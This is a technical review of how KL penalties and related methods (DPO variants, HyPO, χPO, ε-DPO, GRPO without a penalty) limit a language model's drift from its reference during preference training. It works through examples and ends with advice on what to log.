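The online term cut drift by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, and both reductions were much larger than the variation between seeds. Win rate clearly improved for the larger model, but the smaller model's gain could be partly chance.

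The penalty that achieved this was tiny. At a KL of 45, lambda times KL is 0.0045, while the DPO loss starts at 0.69. A likely reason is that much of DPO's drift does nothing to lower its loss, so even a weak penalty can limit that drift.

HyPO's models were still far from their reference. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 27 is at least 0.5 per token, about as much as Kruzhilov measured for plain DPO at beta 0.01. Song and colleagues don't report a DPO run with a larger beta, so their results show that the online term reduces drift at a given beta, but not that it works better than raising beta.

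They then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model for five epochs with each method and tracked the KL on 300 validation examples. HyPO limited the drift from prolonged training better than DPO, even though both losses nominally regularize toward the same reference.

HyPO also did better than DPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaging 8.09 on MT-Bench compared with 7.75 for DPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4%. This version of HyPO also penalized long responses, so the KL term may not account for all of the improvement. Generating the samples increased training time from 3 hours to 18. On the summaries, HyPO's win rate remained below published results for PPO.

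### The same loss with different samples

HyPO's new samples carry no labels, so they can only restrain the model. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested the opposite combination, with labelled fresh pairs and no separate penalty. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training and changed only the source of the pairs. (Their printed formula has a target of beta/2 instead of 1/(2 · beta), which would reverse the role they give beta.)

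An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model replaced human judges and relabelled the response pairs in four datasets: Reddit summaries, dialogues about helpfulness, dialogues about harmlessness, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The offline runs trained directly on these pairs. The online runs started from the same labels, but used them to train a smaller preference model, which then judged new pairs that the model wrote during training. The offline results pooled several learning rates, betas and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting.

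In both cases, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew, so fresh pairs did not prevent drift or overoptimization. But at equal KL the online models generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets, especially for summaries and helpfulness.

The researchers tested five explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
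| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online model | Win rates only slightly above the starting model's |
| Preference models rank responses more accurately than offline-trained models do | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | True, but accuracy did not predict win rate |
| The loss compares two responses | Train only on the better response of each pair | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
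| The models are too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because every update is the same. A little shuffling did no harm, but more shuffling greatly reduced quality. The pairs themselves were the same throughout, so quality depended on whether the model trained on responses it was likely to write at that moment.

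The coverage explanation may still be partly right. Shuffled data did as well as online training when the model trained only on the better responses. With larger models and the IPO loss, shuffled data also came much closer to online training on two of the three tasks, so coverage may explain more of the gap at the sizes developers use today.

Online models wrote better responses than offline models, even though they ranked only about half of the dataset's pairs correctly, or slightly fewer, compared with 60% to 70% for offline models. The more successful offline datasets had at least one response from the starting model in each pair, which makes them close to the data an online run would use in its first steps.

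This study cannot say whether sampling or the penalty makes the difference, because fresh pairs change both. They tell the model how good its current responses are, and they also make the restraint inside the loss act on those responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute the gap to the restraint. They show that when the pairs come from the reference model, the gradient of half the squared margin is

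2 · (average of L · g) + 2 · (forward KL) · (average of g),

where L is a response's log-ratio, g is the gradient of its log-probability, and the averages run over the reference model's responses. They interpret the second part as pushing down the reference's responses, more strongly as the model drifts. That reading takes the part in isolation. If every reference response has lost the same share of its probability, the two parts cancel, so the restraint does not cause such a fall but does nothing to correct it either.

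They also compared this gradient with the true KL gradient in a problem with four responses. The two pointed in nearly the same direction at large beta, but their agreement fell quickly at small beta and could turn negative.

In HyPO, adding only a KL penalty on the model's own samples reduced drift and raised win rates. HyPO still trailed PPO, which suggests that preference labels on fresh responses help too, though Song and colleagues also consider that a separate reward model may generalize better. Adding the labels and the penalty separately, and comparing the results at equal KL, would help show how much each contributes.

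### When the reference moves

Some online methods replace the reference model during training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* describes an online DPO procedure in which each round uses the previous round's model as its reference and then generates new pairs. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning in the same kind of rounds, with a fixed penalty strength.

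Beta then limits each round but not the total. Suppose the rewards stay the same and every round reaches its optimum. The first round multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/beta) and rescales, and the second multiplies the result by the same factor again. After m rounds the model is proportional to

ref(y) · exp(m · r(y)/beta),

which is the optimum of a single round with beta divided by m. The table shows this for the earlier example, in which the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 0.

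| Rounds at beta 1 | Probability of A | Reverse KL from the previous round | Reverse KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | below 0.0001 | 0.69 |

A developer who checked only the distance from the previous round would see it shrink toward zero while the total distance from the original reference model kept growing. Adding up the distances for each round doesn't give the total, because KL divergences are not additive. The first three sum to 0.21, but the total is 0.50. The general limit also grows, from 2R/beta after one round to 2mR/beta after m rounds. The extra drift of TR-DPO, the offline variant with a moving reference, fits this calculation.

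Updating the reference can help if the reward model or the preference pairs improve each round, since the original reference may by then be a poor model to stay close to. But if the judge makes the same error every round, that error compounds.

Reinforcement learning code often contains two frozen models that are easy to confuse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* distinguishes the reference, usually a fixed copy of the starting model, from the sampling copy, which writes the samples and is refreshed during training. PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how much each update can gain by changing a token's probability relative to the sampling copy. Clipping steadies individual updates but does not keep the model close to its starting point.

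A KL penalty can stabilize training even without a reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains its models from scratch, so its GRPO runs instead penalize distance from the latest copy of the model used for sampling, with beta at 0.04. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. These runs don't measure drift from a starting model.

### Training with no penalty at all

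When beta is zero, the objective contains only the reward, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. Yet models trained this way can stay close to their starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for supervised fine-tuning and for GRPO without a KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their earlier abilities than the supervised models and had a smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

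To find out why, they compared four methods on the science questions. GRPO and a simpler method that reinforces only correct answers trained on the model's own samples, while supervised fine-tuning and a version of SimPO trained on fixed answers. The first two drifted less at the same accuracy. SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning even though it also learns from wrong answers, so the source of the samples mattered more than whether training included wrong answers. The comparison did not include DPO itself, and this SimPO loss has no reference model.

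The paper's theoretical explanation applies to rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers with probability 0.6. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. This distribution is the closest to the original, in reverse KL, of all those that give only correct answers. Its distance from the original is −log(0.4), or 0.92. Training on a supervised dataset that happened to contain only the second answer would lead to a distance of 2.30.

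The smallest drift that lets a model solve a problem every time is minus the natural logarithm of its initial success rate. A model that initially solves the problem once in a thousand attempts has to drift at least 6.9 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods converge to this closest solution under suitable conditions. One condition is that the family of models is convex, which is generally not true of neural networks. Even in a simple case, ordinary gradient steps tend to stay close to the reference model, but not as close as possible. If each answer in the example has its own softmax score, small steps favour the correct answer that was already likelier. When accuracy reaches 99%, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and the reverse KL is 1.02, compared with a minimum of 0.86 for that accuracy.

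The argument also depends on many answers being equally good. A learned reward model gives almost every response a different score, so without a penalty the best policy is to produce only the top-scoring response, no matter how rarely the reference model produced it. *RL's Razor* therefore gives little reason to drop the penalty when the reward comes from human preferences.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without the penalty, using GRPO with beta at 0.05 and at zero on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, again with rewards of 0 or 1. The models learned and forgot similar amounts either way, except when Llama models were trained on instruction-following. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning forgot much less when the current model wrote new training answers at the start of each epoch, so samples don't have to come from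 the very latest version of the model to reduce forgetting.

The KL figures in *Retaining by Doing* are less conclusive, because the stated GRPO setting for those runs includes the penalty. For Llama-3.2-1B, the forward KL after instruction-following training was 2.6 with GRPO and 61.1 with supervised fine-tuning. On an arithmetic puzzle, GRPO's figure was also much lower than supervised fine-tuning's, at 70.6 against 1,254.7, but it was not small. In simulations, reinforcement learning also caused more forgetting when the target was further from what the model could already do.

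Chen and colleagues also question how well KL predicts forgetting, because the correlation across their runs was only 0.52. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that a curve fitted to forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. Lambert's textbook quotes the 96% and describes forgetting as directly proportional to KL, a stronger claim than either study supports.

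Training on fresh samples can still make a model worse. In *Where to Look* (2026), a study of models that search for a target viewpoint, GRPO lowered the success rate from 24.8% to 15.0% at beta 0.05 and to 9.4% at beta 0.01. The larger beta reduced the decline but did not prevent it. The study does not report KL for these runs, so the decline may have come from a poor training signal rather than from drift away from the reference model.

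### Do current recipes keep the penalty?

Many recent recipes for mathematical reasoning drop the KL term. *TACLer* (2026) removes it to give the model more freedom to improve, citing earlier work that found no loss of stability. *F-GRPO* (2026) also omits it from its main runs, but tests it as a control with two coefficients, of which 0.001 worked better. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the term because two models did not fit in the memory of its two GPUs.

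In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty changed the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B only slightly. The paper infers from this that the model did not move far from its starting point, but does not measure the distance.

Other developers adjust the penalty to the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. This makes sense when a program checks the answers, because there is no reward model to exploit. For learned rewards, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the penalty as a typical part of RLHF.

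When the KL penalty is kept with a coefficient of 0.001, it may do little to limit drift. With rewards of 0 or 1, the reward can rise by at most 1, so the general limit on KL divergence is 1/beta, or 1,000 nats. GRPO usually also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which is at most about one half for rewards of 0 or 1. This at least roughly doubles the differences in reward, so the same beta has even less effect.

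## Which changes to DPO keep the model closer, and at what cost?

Sampling from the current model during training limits its drift directly but slows training considerably. Many proposed changes keep the fixed dataset and instead alter the loss, the role of beta or the weight of each pair. Not all of them aim to reduce drift, and some papers measure success only by the probability of chosen responses or by chat benchmarks, neither of which measures the KL divergence from the reference model.

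### Holding up the chosen response

One group of fixes targets likelihood displacement. If L_c and L_r are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the margin is L_c − L_r.

DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues (2024), subtracts a penalty inside the loss whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model:

−log σ(beta · (L_c − L_r − k · max(0, −L_c))).

Suppose the log-ratio is −10 for the chosen response and −30 for the rejected one, beta is 0.1 and k is 5. DPO's margin is then 20, and the gradient with respect to the margin has shrunk to 12% of beta. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty of 50, which lowers the margin to −30 and brings the gradient back up to 95% of beta. But the penalty doesn't limit how rare the rejected response can become, so training can still lower the loss indefinitely on a pair that no other data contradict by making that response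 rarer.

A simpler change is to add a supervised term, which subtracts w · log p(chosen) from the loss. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this stopped the displacement but improved refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did. If the responses in the term are samples from the reference model, the average of log p(y) equals minus the forward KL plus a constant, so the term penalizes forward KL without needing new samples.

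DPO-Shift reduces the weight of the rejected response by a factor f slightly below 1:

−log σ(beta · (L_c − f · L_r)).

Under DPO, lowering both log-ratios by 100 leaves the loss unchanged. With f at 0.95, the same drop reduces the quantity in the outer brackets by 5, so the loss rises. Yang and colleagues compare one training step under each loss. Compared with a DPO step, theirs changes the average log-probability of chosen responses by an additional (1 − f) · u, and a smoothed count of correctly ordered pairs by an additional (1 − f) · v. The term u is a weighted average of g_c·g_r, the dot product of the chosen and rejected responses' gradients, and v is a weighted average of g_c·g_r − |g_r|².

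For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback test pairs, u was positive and v negative on average, and v was negative for 82% of pairs. The chosen responses therefore become more probable but the margin becomes smaller, and a smaller f increases both effects. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping f close to 1, either fixed or changing linearly during training. They report better MT-Bench scores than DPO's, but their theorem covers ordering and the probability of chosen responses, not KL.

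### One scale for these losses

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, compare such losses by the weights they put on two gradients. Any loss that depends only on the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses moves the parameters up along g_c, the gradient of the chosen log-probability, and down along g_r, the gradient of the rejected one. These losses differ only in how they weight the two directions, and DPO always weights them equally.

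Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and suppose it is positive. To first order, a step avoids lowering the chosen response or raising the rejected one exactly when the chosen weight divided by the rejected weight lies between

ρ · |g_r|/|g_c| and |g_r|/(ρ · |g_c|).

In an earlier example, g_c had length 1, g_r had length 2 and their dot product was 1.2, so the cosine is 0.6 and the range is 1.2 to 3.3. DPO's ratio of 1 is below this range, which is why both responses became less likely. The table shows the same calculation for the repairs, with changes in units of the step size times the current push.

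| Loss | Ratio of weights | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Growth of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | −0.20 | −2.80 | 2.60 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.14 | −2.60 | 2.46 |
| Supervised term equal to the push | 2 | +0.80 | −1.60 | 2.40 |
| Supervised term ten times the push | 11 | +9.80 | +9.20 | 0.60 |
| DPO-Positive, k = 5, penalty active | 6 | +4.80 | +3.20 | 1.60 |
| Reward calibration | 2 | +0.57 | −1.13 | 1.70 |

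Every change slows the growth of the margin on this pair. The two rows for the supervised term can describe the same run at different times. The term's weight w stays fixed while DPO's gradient shrinks, so a term that balances the gradient early can dominate it later and raise the probability of both responses. Chen and colleagues observed this with CPO, which includes a supervised term and has no reference model. CPO's ratio often reached or passed the upper limit.

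The paper's own fix, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients so that the ratio of weights equals |g_r|/|g_c|, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Computing exact gradient lengths would take a lot of compute, so the method estimates them from the output layer or the last adapter layers and smooths the estimates over recent steps. It lengthened training on Mistral-7B from about 11 hours to 11.4.

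The two largest gains in average benchmark score, both on Mistral-7B, came from training runs that had broken down without calibration. After one epoch on UltraFeedback, calibration raised the DPO-trained model's score from 24.3 to 36.4. The uncalibrated model scored 22.7% on ARC, a science test with mostly four options per question, and 11.7% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten, both close to chance. Models trained with five of the other six losses scored about 36 without calibration. The model trained with the sixth scored only 16.5, and calibration raised that to 36.3. For Qwen2.5-7B, where the DPO run had not broken down, the gain was 0.5 points. Chen and colleagues call the method a stabilizer for weak runs, and their figures support that description better than a claim of general improvement.

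These studies tracked log-probabilities rather than KL. A model can keep its chosen responses likely and still drift from the reference by raising the probability of responses outside the data. Preventing every fall in the probability of chosen responses also has a drawback, because some displacement is part of the solution DPO is meant to find. The case for these terms is strongest where displacement is known to do harm, as it did with refusals.

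### Why a small KL allows a huge ratio

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that the KL penalty itself is at fault. Suppose a model matches the reference except that it moves 1% of its probability to a single response with reference probability 10^−30. That response becomes 10^28 times more likely, but the forward KL is 0.01 and the reverse KL is 0.63, both of which would look reassuringly small.

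The ratio matters because a reward learned from the reference model's responses can be badly wrong elsewhere. An average over the trained model's responses equals an average over the reference's responses with each one weighted by p(y)/ref(y). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

average error on the trained model's responses ≤ √(average ratio × average squared error on the reference's responses),

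where the average ratio is the mean of p(y)/ref(y) over the trained model's own responses. It is 1 when the models are identical, and in the example it is 10^26. No such bound holds with KL in place of the average ratio. The chi-squared divergence is the average ratio up to a shift and a constant factor, so penalizing it limits how far errors in the reward can mislead the model.

Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, penalizes the chi-squared divergence and the reverse KL together. The chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward breaks down, and the KL part prevents this. Repeating DPO's algebra with the combined penalty replaces log z, for a ratio z = p(y)/ref(y), with

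φ(z) = z + log z.

The loss for a pair becomes −log σ(beta · (φ(z_c) − φ(z_r))), where z_c and z_r are the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The method also clips the product inside σ to the range from −2R to 2R, where rewards range from 0 to R. A pair outside that range has no gradient, so clipping alone can stop a pair with one label from changing the model indefinitely.

At the optimum, χPO makes a response at most 1 + R/beta times as likely as the reference does. With the ordinary penalty, the limit is exp(R/beta). For R = 1 and beta = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000, so the reverse KL with χPO is at most log 11, or 2.4 nats per response, compared with 10 nats under the ordinary penalty.

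In the earlier example, DPO overestimated the reward of a one-in-10,000 response by 10 and then produced that response almost every time. With the same error, χPO would produce it about 1% of the time if all the other rewards were equal.

The new term also helps the chosen response, but only up to a point. Differentiating φ shows that each response's weight in the gradient is proportional to 1 + z. If the chosen response is twice as likely as under the reference (z = 2) and the rejected one is a fifth as likely (z = 0.2), the chosen response gets 3/1.2, or 2.5, times the weight of the rejected one. But once both responses have become far less likely than under the reference, both values of z are near zero and the loss behaves like DPO's, so the term cannot be relied on to raise the probability of a chosen response that has already fallen that far.

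### A case where DPO extrapolates badly

The paper gives an example with four responses, shown here for 100 preference pairs. Response A has reference probability 0.5 and reward 0.5. B and C each have probability 0.005, and D has the remaining 0.49. B has reward 1, while C and D have reward 0. The learner knows all this except which of B and C has reward 1.

There is a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in any of the 100 pairs. In that case, the data don't determine the answer, and the learner may wrongly guess C. The table shows the result of that guess for each method at beta 0.1.

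| | A | B | C | D | Reverse KL | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.26 |
| DPO | 0.40 | below 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.003 | 2.7 | 0.20 |
| χPO | 0.93 | below 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

DPO ends up worse than the reference. It also lowers the probability of A, even though A usually beats D in the data, so the example reproduces likelihood displacement. χPO moves most of its probability to A, the only good response the data cover.

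A larger beta helps DPO to some extent, with its average reward reaching 0.42 at a beta of about 0.22. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that this compromise remains poor as the dataset grows, because DPO at its best approaches the reward of A exponentially more slowly than χPO at its best.

DPO with a supervised term fails on the same construction. Earlier guarantees for that combination assumed that the set of models is convex, meaning that the network can express any blend of two models it can express. Real networks do not satisfy this condition. The paper proves that without it, adding the supervised term does not ensure that the result matches a model the data cover well. This is less surprising given how weakly forward KL penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference model, since a response with reference probability 10^−30 could take 1% of the output while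 adding only 0.01 to the forward KL.

### What χPO guarantees and what it achieved

χPO's main theorem compares the trained model with any other model one might hope to match. With a suitable beta, the shortfall in average reward is at most a constant times

√(average ratio of the model to match / number of pairs).

This requires much less of the data than the global coverage DPO needs. The theorem still assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent the ideal solution and that implied rewards are bounded. Its constant grows as exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5. The best beta depends on the average ratio of the model to match, which nobody knows in advance. The theorem also gives only a weak guarantee about a model that relies on responses the reference almost never writes, because that model's average ratio is very large.

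The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates averaged over three seeds, with standard errors in brackets.

| Beta | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% (1.3) | 55.8% (2.1) |
| | 2 | 56.1% (0.6) | 50.3% (0.8) |
| | 4 | 48.0% (1.6) | 38.0% (0.7) |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% (1.6) | 14.7% (3.9) |
| | 2 | 52.8% (2.3) | 3.4% (1.5) |
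| | 4 | 51.6% (0.8) | 0.5% (0.2) |

The researchers measured KL, and χPO stayed much closer to the reference than DPO at the same beta. But the same beta is a stricter setting in χPO, because it multiplies two penalties instead of one. At each method's best setting in the table, the difference is 0.7 points, well within the noise. χPO's clear benefit is that it tolerates a beta that is too small or a run that is too long, though only within limits, as the drop to 48.0% shows.

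The limit on the ratio also blocks useful changes, which is a serious drawback when the best answers are rare under the reference model. With R = 1 and beta = 0.1, a response that the reference model produces once in 1,000 times can reach a probability of at most 1.1%, however good it is. Allowing it to reach 50% would require a beta of about 0.002.

### Adapting beta during training

Other methods keep DPO's loss and vary beta. Wu and colleagues (2024) propose β-DPO, which raises beta when the margins in a batch are large. They reason that pairs with a wide gap in quality teach the model little and call for more cautious updates. Lee and colleagues object that β-DPO sets one value for a whole batch, so the result depends on how the data is split into batches.

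ε-DPO chooses a beta for each pair. It estimates how strongly the model would favour the chosen response if training had used a slightly smaller or larger beta. If the smaller value would separate the two responses better, the pair's beta becomes beta/(1 + ε). If the larger value would, the pair's beta becomes beta/(1 − ε). Otherwise beta stays the same. The average of these betas over the batch is the starting value for the next step.

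The estimates take almost no extra computation. In the ideal solution, changing beta only scales the log-ratios, so the method can extrapolate from the reference model's token scores through the current model's. For whole responses, the same reasoning implies that the smaller beta separates a pair better exactly when the pair's margin is already positive. The method works token by token and rescales each time, so its decisions can differ, but Lee and colleagues found that the pairs receiving a larger beta had smaller margins, which is the opposite of β-DPO's rule.

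It also tends to relax the penalty as training succeeds. With ε at 0.01, if 60% of the pairs in each batch lower beta and 40% raise it, beta halves in about 360 steps. In measurements on Llama 3, forward KL rose faster when ε was larger.

On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B to 46.4%, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO. The DPO and β-DPO figures come from other papers, not from matched runs. With Mistral-7B, the gain over DPO was 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.9 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. In a plot of win rate against KL on HH-RLHF, ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO and had a better trade-off between win rate and KL than TR-DPO. ε-DPO improves performance for a given amount of drift, but it is not a tighter restraint on drift.

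### Separating beta from the step size

Kruzhilov's normalized loss is the DPO loss divided by beta, minus a constant:

(1/beta) · log((1 + exp(−beta · margin))/2).

The gradient of this loss with respect to the margin has magnitude σ(−beta · margin), which starts at one half for any beta. As beta approaches zero, the loss becomes −margin/2, so the gradient is the same at every margin. Runs with beta set to exactly zero were less stable than the others.

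The normalized loss also shows some drift that the ordinary DPO loss does not. A margin of 50 at beta 0.01 and a margin of 25 at beta 0.02 both give an ordinary loss of 0.474, but their normalized losses are −21.9 and −11.0. The normalized loss still measures the margin and not the KL.

The change doesn't restrain the model any further, and its main risk is that people will use too high a learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the learning rate has to be multiplied by beta to reproduce an ordinary DPO run. Switching losses at a beta of 0.01 without changing the learning rate makes the steps 100 times as large.

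### Reweighting old responses

Importance sampling reweights a fixed dataset to approximate fresh samples from the current model. If the reference model wrote the responses, multiplying each one's contribution by p(y)/ref(y) gives, on average, the same result as sampling from the current model. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) apply this to DPO and related losses, and cap the weights to keep them stable. They report less overoptimization, particularly at small beta.

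The weights shrink quickly. A pair with log-ratios of −20 and −40 gets a combined weight of e^−60, so it effectively drops out of training. Dropping it is reasonable because the current model would almost never write either response, and doing so stops the loss from lowering their probabilities further. But the model then learns only from the remaining pairs. By a standard rule of thumb, the effective size of a weighted sample is its actual size divided by the average ratio, the same quantity that χPO penalizes. At an average ratio of 1,000, a set of 36,000 responses has an effective size of about 36.

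Reweighting works best while the model is still near the reference, which is when it is least needed. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the original bias. Reweighting also cannot make up for responses missing from the data.

### When the reference is wrong

All these methods aim to limit drift from the reference model, or at least to allow it selectively. But a penalty strong enough to prevent all drift would also keep the model from improving on the reference. Liu and colleagues found that a weaker penalty improved chat scores up to a point.

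Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, describe a problem they call premature satisfaction. When the reference ranks a pair wrongly, DPO's push can weaken before the model ranks it correctly, because the push depends on how far the model has moved relative to the reference. Suppose the reference gives the rejected response the higher log-probability by 3, and training has reduced this gap to 1. The model still ranks the pair wrongly, but it has improved on the reference by 2. At beta 1, DPO's push has fallen to 12% of beta, compared with 73% for a loss that ignores the reference.

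Their repair treats the reference as neutral on such pairs, subtracting the reference model's preference for the chosen response only when that preference is positive. The method is called HyPO, for Hybrid-DPO, and is unrelated to Song and colleagues' HyPO. In a comparison on Llama 3 8B with otherwise identical settings, the model trained with HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and its answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time.

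The average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO includes the effects of two other changes, a stronger reference model and an additional margin that every pair has to reach. In an ablation on Llama 3, plain DPO scored 8.9 points below the full method on average, and removing both additions lowered the average score by 4.2 points. The change to the reference term therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain.

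At common settings, the push fades more slowly than in the worked example. At beta 0.1, the same pair still has a push of 45% of beta, compared with 52% without the reference. The effect becomes serious when the reference prefers the rejected response by 30 or more in total log-probability, which can easily happen when summing over hundreds of tokens. Length alone can produce such a gap, since a longer response usually has a lower total log-probability whatever its quality. Forcing the model to reverse that order may then teach it about length instead of quality.

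The repair also pushes the model to move more where the reference disagrees with the label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if the label is wrong and the reference is right, their loss can amplify the error. Wrong labels are common in preference data. Yuan and colleagues report only rankings and benchmark scores, so the repair's effect on KL divergence is unknown.

A strict penalty for drifting from the reference model makes sense when the reference is capable and the preference labels are noisy. A looser penalty makes sense when the reference is weak and the labels have been carefully checked, but the model still needs monitoring because it can exploit errors in the data as well as correct the reference.

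### What to log during training

The most direct measurement of drift is the reverse KL on fresh samples. At each checkpoint, the current model generates responses to a fixed set of held-out prompts, and both it and the reference model compute each response's log-probability. The log should include the average log-ratio per response and per token, along with the average length, so that a change in length is not mistaken for a change in drift. If log-ratios have a standard deviation of 20 nats, the average over 256 independent responses has a standard error of 1.25 nats.

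The average should not be the only figure, because a response that makes up 1% of the output can have an enormous ratio while the KL stays below 1. A sample of 256 responses has a 92% chance of containing it. Saving and reading the responses with the highest log-ratios is an easy way to find out what the model has started to overproduce.

The log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses are best plotted separately, on held-out pairs and before multiplying by beta, because the margin between them doesn't show whether both have fallen. A falling curve is a reason to look at samples, but doesn't by itself justify adding a supervised term.

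The choice between checkpoints has to be based on held-out quality. A length-controlled comparison with the reference model measures what the training was meant to improve, and a few tests of unrelated skills show whether other abilities have changed. If KL keeps rising while quality is flat, the extra drift isn't improving the model, and an earlier checkpoint or a larger beta is the natural response. If quality falls while KL is still low, a stricter penalty is unlikely to help, and the labels or the reference model are the first things to check.
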